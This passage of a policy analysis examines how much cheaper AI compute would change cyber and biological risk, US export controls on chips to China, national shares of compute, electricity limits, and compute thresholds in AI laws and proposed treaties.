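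Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the article replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Cheap compute would let defenders find flaws and write fixes faster, but hospitals would still need time to test and install them. A surplus would therefore probably favour attackers at first, then help defenders more once they had automated testing and installation.

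In biology, defence may be harder. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Some specialised biological models also need very little compute. Training the first version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $160 of computing at today's rental prices. Models of that size are already cheap to train, so a surplus would make little difference to who can build them.

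## What governments would gain and lose

Governments have two ways to control AI that work because compute is scarce. The United States decides who may buy advanced chips, and laws in the European Union and several American states apply to models whose training uses more than a set number of operations. A large fall in the cost of compute could strengthen or weaken each of these controls, depending on what caused it.

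### National shares of AI compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power in AI chips has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures. The same report puts China's share at 18% by number of chips, so the average chip in China is only about half as powerful as the world average.

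Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China's share in both gigawatts and H100-equivalents. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports much higher figures from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, but these cover computing capacity in general, which probably includes many ordinary servers.

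| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power of AI chips since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Europe 2031 | AI compute in gigawatts | Not given | 11.5% |
| Europe 2031 | AI compute in H100-equivalents | Not given | 5% |
| Li | Computing capacity in general | 46% | 21% |

The two Europe 2031 figures together imply that China's AI hardware does about 40% as much computing per watt as everyone else's. That will matter if electricity becomes the main limit.

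China makes few of its own AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its output at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026, although the Chinese state has put more than $150 billion into the industry since 2014. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the main obstacle to higher output is that the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Most of China's AI compute must therefore come from foreign chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

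Price has been less of a problem for China than quantity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares Huawei's Ascend 910B with Nvidia's H100 and finds that it had a third of the speed at a third of the price. An operation therefore cost the same on either chip, but Chinese buyers could not get nearly as many of them. (The comparison leaves out memory bandwidth.)

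Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that the site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI hardware but only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. They expect it to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

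### American export controls in December 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have gotten around the controls mainly by smuggling chips and by renting them in other countries.

Renting may be the larger of the two. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If China had 10% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it had about 2 million at home, so the 1 million rented in 2026 would add half as much again, none of which counts toward China's national share when shares are based on where chips are located.

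Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The estimate is very uncertain, and at its upper bound, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer and higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, enough power for about a million H100s. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia therefore counts toward China's figure but not Taiwan's.

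Many of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain such high prices. They count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. The prices are good evidence of substantial smuggling, but they aren't enough to work out exactly how many AI chips were involved.

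In November 2026 the US government acted against remote access. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
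- **Five more countries.** Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- **Older rules.** The government has formally withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025. That rule had also put controls on model weights.

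Performance is measured as a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would do about 10^25 FLOP in a year. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to train a fairly large model without the provider needing this licence.

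Nanos and colleagues note another gap, which is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A separate rule would extend restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. But the November rule is having some effect. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre owners there are trying to sell their chips.

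### If only American allies can make the cheap chips

If suppliers in the United States and allied countries made computing ten times cheaper and Chinese factories could not copy the advance, the American advantage over China would depend mostly on how much of the allied supply reached China, legally or not. This assumes that for every 100 units of computing power the allied suppliers produce today, 75 go to the United States, and that China makes one unit of its own.

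| Share of allied supply that reaches China | American advantage today | After a tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 to 1 | 750 to 1 |
| 1% | 38 to 1 | 68 to 1 |
| 3% | 19 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| 10% | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

A surplus would hardly change the American lead over China if a tenth of the chips still reached China, as roughly a tenth did between 2022 and 2026. But it would make good enforcement of export controls more valuable. Cutting the share of chips that reach China from 3% to 1% would double the lead today and nearly triple it in a surplus.

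Enforcement could get easier or harder. If the same chips cost less, a smuggler would make less money on each one while paying the same for transport and bribes. If each chip did ten times as much work, a smuggler could carry the same computing power in a tenth of the boxes.

The fall in price would also undermine one of the main arguments for the controls. IFP argues that while chip supply is tight, the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 it exports, because the same factories could have made a better chip for an American buyer. Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China by the time IFP wrote. If chips were plentiful, selling one to China would no longer take one away from an American company. Supporters of the controls would then have to argue that a larger lead over China is worth the lost sales, and chipmakers with unsold stock would push hard against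 the controls.

### If anyone can make them

Export controls would lose most of their effect if a cheap new chip did not require the equipment that China cannot buy. China's share of AI compute would then depend on how much its companies and government were willing to spend and how fast they could build data centres. The United States would lose the most influence, but the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would also lose some, because the rest of the world now depends on their machines and factories.

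A published algorithm would have a similar effect much sooner. It would let each country train better models with the chips it already had, without changing any country's share of compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, America's 7-to-1 compute advantage amounts to a lead of about nine months. After a tenfold saving in compute, China could immediately train a model like today's best American ones (the access effect again), while American companies moved on to larger ones.

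Export controls take years to work, so their value also depends on when a surplus arrives. A limit on finished chips might affect Chinese models within about two years, and a limit on chipmaking equipment within about five. If computing power became far cheaper in 2028 through a method that didn't need the restricted equipment, the United States would have little time to find another source of leverage.

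### If electricity is the remaining limit

Once chips are cheap and plentiful everywhere, the advantage goes to whoever can supply them with power. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and the United States about 4,300. If each gave 5% of that to AI, China could run 54 gigawatts of AI data centres and the United States 25. China would then have more than twice as much compute as the United States if their hardware were equally efficient, but slightly less if China's did only 40% as much computing per watt. Controls that kept the most efficient chips out of China would still matter for this reason.

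China has also added more than 20 times as much electricity generation as the United States since 2005, and its government can override local opposition. The Gulf states can move quickly too, but together they generated only about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. They are also risky places for valuable equipment. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain.

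Critics of export controls argue that less efficient chips are good enough where power is cheap. A chip that needs four times as much electricity for the same work costs no more to power if electricity is a quarter of the price. On this view, data centres will move to wherever chips and power together are cheapest, and a ban on chip exports works mostly like a large tax.

Cheap electricity alone would not make up for less efficient chips, because the buildings and power equipment would also have to be four times as large. The earlier estimates put buildings and equipment at $0.59 per chip-hour and electricity at $0.19, for a total of $0.78. For the same work, the less efficient chips would need $2.36 of buildings and equipment at American prices and $0.19 of cheap electricity, or $2.55 in total, even if the chips themselves were free. A government that considered AI vital might gladly pay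 the difference, and it might build more cheaply.

Supporters of the controls also reply that China cannot yet make enough chips to use its advantage in electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that China has more than enough electricity and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. Imperfect controls can also work. Sanctions did not stop Russia from exporting oil, but they forced it to sell at a discount. The critics' argument is fairly weak while Chinese factories remain the bottleneck, but it would become much stronger if anyone could make cheap chips.

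### Advice to democracies, and Europe's share

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host most of the world's AI compute. They say that the aim should be to shift relative progress towards democracies, without speeding up AI construction overall. Because their cost model makes delay the most expensive problem, most of their domestic advice is about getting power sooner:

- Give faster reviews to projects that meet public goals, such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades.
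- Charge developers as their requests advance, so that speculative projects leave the queue.
- Let data centres connect earlier if they agree to use less power at peak times.
- Make it easier to use temporary on-site power, especially solar panels with batteries.
- Support factories that make transformers and other scarce parts, if a lack of investment is really what holds them back.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against subsidies, since data centres that get power quickly are already very profitable. India has offered foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save one 100-megawatt site more than $500 million. They think faster approvals would probably cost the government less. They also criticise the European Union's plan for large public-private data centres. The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, when OpenAI's site in Abilene received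 its first chips, but construction of the European centres had not begun a year later.

One foreign policy recommendation is a loose coalition of democracies. Its members would speed up checks on one another's investments, agree on common safety and transparency rules, do joint safety research and work together on critical minerals. The United States would give members better access to chips.

A surplus would change the value of some of this advice. Preferential access to chips is a strong reason to join only while chips are scarce. Faster grid connections would be worth more to governments, because power would be the main limit on compute. But they might be worth less to companies if rents had fallen, which would weaken the case against subsidies.

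Europe 2031 projects that, if current plans go ahead, the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The United States would have slightly less than 70% of that, China 15%, Europe about 5% and the rest of the world 11%. Europe's capacity would reach almost 21 gigawatts, about ten times what it will have at the end of 2026, but its share would barely change. This includes projects that companies have announced but may never build.

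In a more ambitious version of the projection, Europe reaches 15% by 2031, mostly at the expense of the United States, which loses about nine percentage points. The projection assumes that European data centres would not add to the world total, because factories are making nearly as many chips as they can. That assumption would fail in a surplus. If chips were sitting unused for lack of electricity, every new European site with power would add compute without taking any from the United States. Governments would then have less reason to compete over chips and more reason to speed up their own permits.

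### Laws that count operations

Compute is also a convenient way to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt from these duties, and the Commission can apply them to a model trained with less compute if it considers that model just as capable.

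California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. All of these developers have some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a detailed safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. This threshold keeps the heaviest paperwork away from universities and young companies that may be able to afford a large training run but not compliance staff.

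An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.44×10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, slightly more than H100s rented for in October 2026, those hours cost about $200 million.

| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | December 2029, on trend | A hundred times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | $2 million | $600,000 | $20,000 |
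| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 7 million | $20 million | $6 million | $200,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 70 million | $200 million | $60 million | $2 million |

If price-performance keeps improving at its current rate, the price of computing power will fall a hundredfold in about 11 and a half years. The thresholds will therefore eventually cover many more developers even without a surplus, and a surplus would only leave lawmakers less time to adapt.

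A $2 million run would also require more efficient chips, because 10^26 FLOP on today's H100s uses about 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which costs more than $8 million at American prices. Developers also have to pay for experiments. If the final run takes between 10% and 23% of research compute, as in the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, a developer with a $2 million run would need a total compute budget of about $9 million to $20 million, which many universities and start-ups could still afford.

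The number of additional developers a law would cover depends on how many have budgets of each size. Suppose ten can afford a 10^26 run today. If each tenfold fall in cost triples that number, a hundredfold fall would raise it to 90. If each multiplies it by ten, it would reach 1,000. A small government office that can study ten developers closely could not do the same for 1,000.

Covering more developers may be reasonable. With the same algorithms, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is just as capable whether the training costs $200 million or $2 million. If such models were dangerous enough to regulate when only a few companies could train them, they could be more dangerous when a thousand organisations can.

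Cheap chips would bring more developers under these laws, but better algorithms would let equally capable models fall outside them. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 will need less than 4×10^24 three years later. That is below both thresholds, so its training compute alone would not trigger oversight. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which uses no extra training compute.

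### International caps on training

To enforce a cap on training compute, inspectors must be able to find any run that breaks it. Today, finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in six months takes about 16,000 H100s and 23 megawatts of power. Governments would have a fair chance of finding a site that size through chip sales, electricity records or satellite images.

Some proposals set the cap much lower. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extreme danger, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap, which gives inspectors plenty of time. Those chips cost about $400,000 today, but would cost $4,000 after a hundredfold fall in price. Inspectors would then have to keep track of equipment that ordinary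 people could buy, and enforcing the treaty would be far harder politically.

A surplus limited to a few suppliers would be easier to manage, since governments could count the chips as they left the factory. If anyone could make the chips, or if a better algorithm made old ones powerful enough, there would be far more hardware than inspectors could find. The overhang objection would also be stronger.

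A government considering caps also has to judge whether its country can slow down without falling behind. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a lead of a few months in research. As AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. A country with that advantage could slow the development of its most advanced models and still be ahead.

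This argument holds only if the ratio lasts. Parrack considers what would happen if the export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. At the end of 2025, China had 5% to 10% of the world's stock, or roughly 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI had 1.7 million. A pooled Chinese project could therefore have matched the largest American one, although combining different chips at many sites would be very difficult. A surplus confined to American allies would make it safer for the United States to slow down, but cheap chips that anyone could make would remove much of the advantage Parrack relies on.

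### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The simplest change would be to raise the threshold as training runs grow. The European Commission already has the power to change its threshold as technology improves. A law could instead cover every run larger than, say, a tenth of the largest so far. With Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP as the largest, the threshold would be 5×10^25 FLOP. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would pass 6×10^27 FLOP within three years.

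A rising threshold keeps the number of developers manageable, but a model that can help someone make a weapon stays just as dangerous after a better one appears, unless defences have improved. Raising the threshold therefore makes more sense for risks that only the newest models pose than for abilities that remain dangerous when many people have them.

A threshold set in dollars would automatically allow more compute as prices fell. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would at first have covered new models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. If compute were a hundred times cheaper, only runs above about 5×10^27 operations would meet the cost test. A dollar threshold has the same weakness as any rising threshold, and developers can also disagree with regulators about what a run cost.

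Rules could apply to companies instead of individual models, as the revenue test partly does. That would cover a large developer's experiments, internal systems and security as well as the model it sells. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a research company with billions of dollars from investors and no product has none, and neither does a government laboratory. A test based on total spending on AI research would catch more of these organizations, though companies could split up their spending to stay below the threshold.

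Rules based on a model's abilities come closest to what governments care about. They would cover a small model that can break into computer systems and leave out a large one that only transcribes speech. But somebody would still have to decide which models to test, and testing thousands would be expensive. Compute could remain useful as a first filter. Models above a low compute threshold would get a short automatic test, and only those that showed a dangerous ability would get full oversight.

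Governments could also check large deployments. Even if training became cheap, running the 190,000 AI workers from the earlier example would take about 0.8 gigawatts. A site that large is hard to hide, and the government could require its owner to know who the customers are and what they are running. More efficient chips would eventually make such sites smaller, but checking deployments would probably keep working longer than limiting training.

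It would do much less about harm that needs only a few copies of a model. A $1,000 attack like GLM-5.3's on Firefox would be too small to notice in a data centre's electricity bill. For risks like that, cheap compute would make governments rely more on testing models before developers release the weights and on fixing vulnerable software faster.
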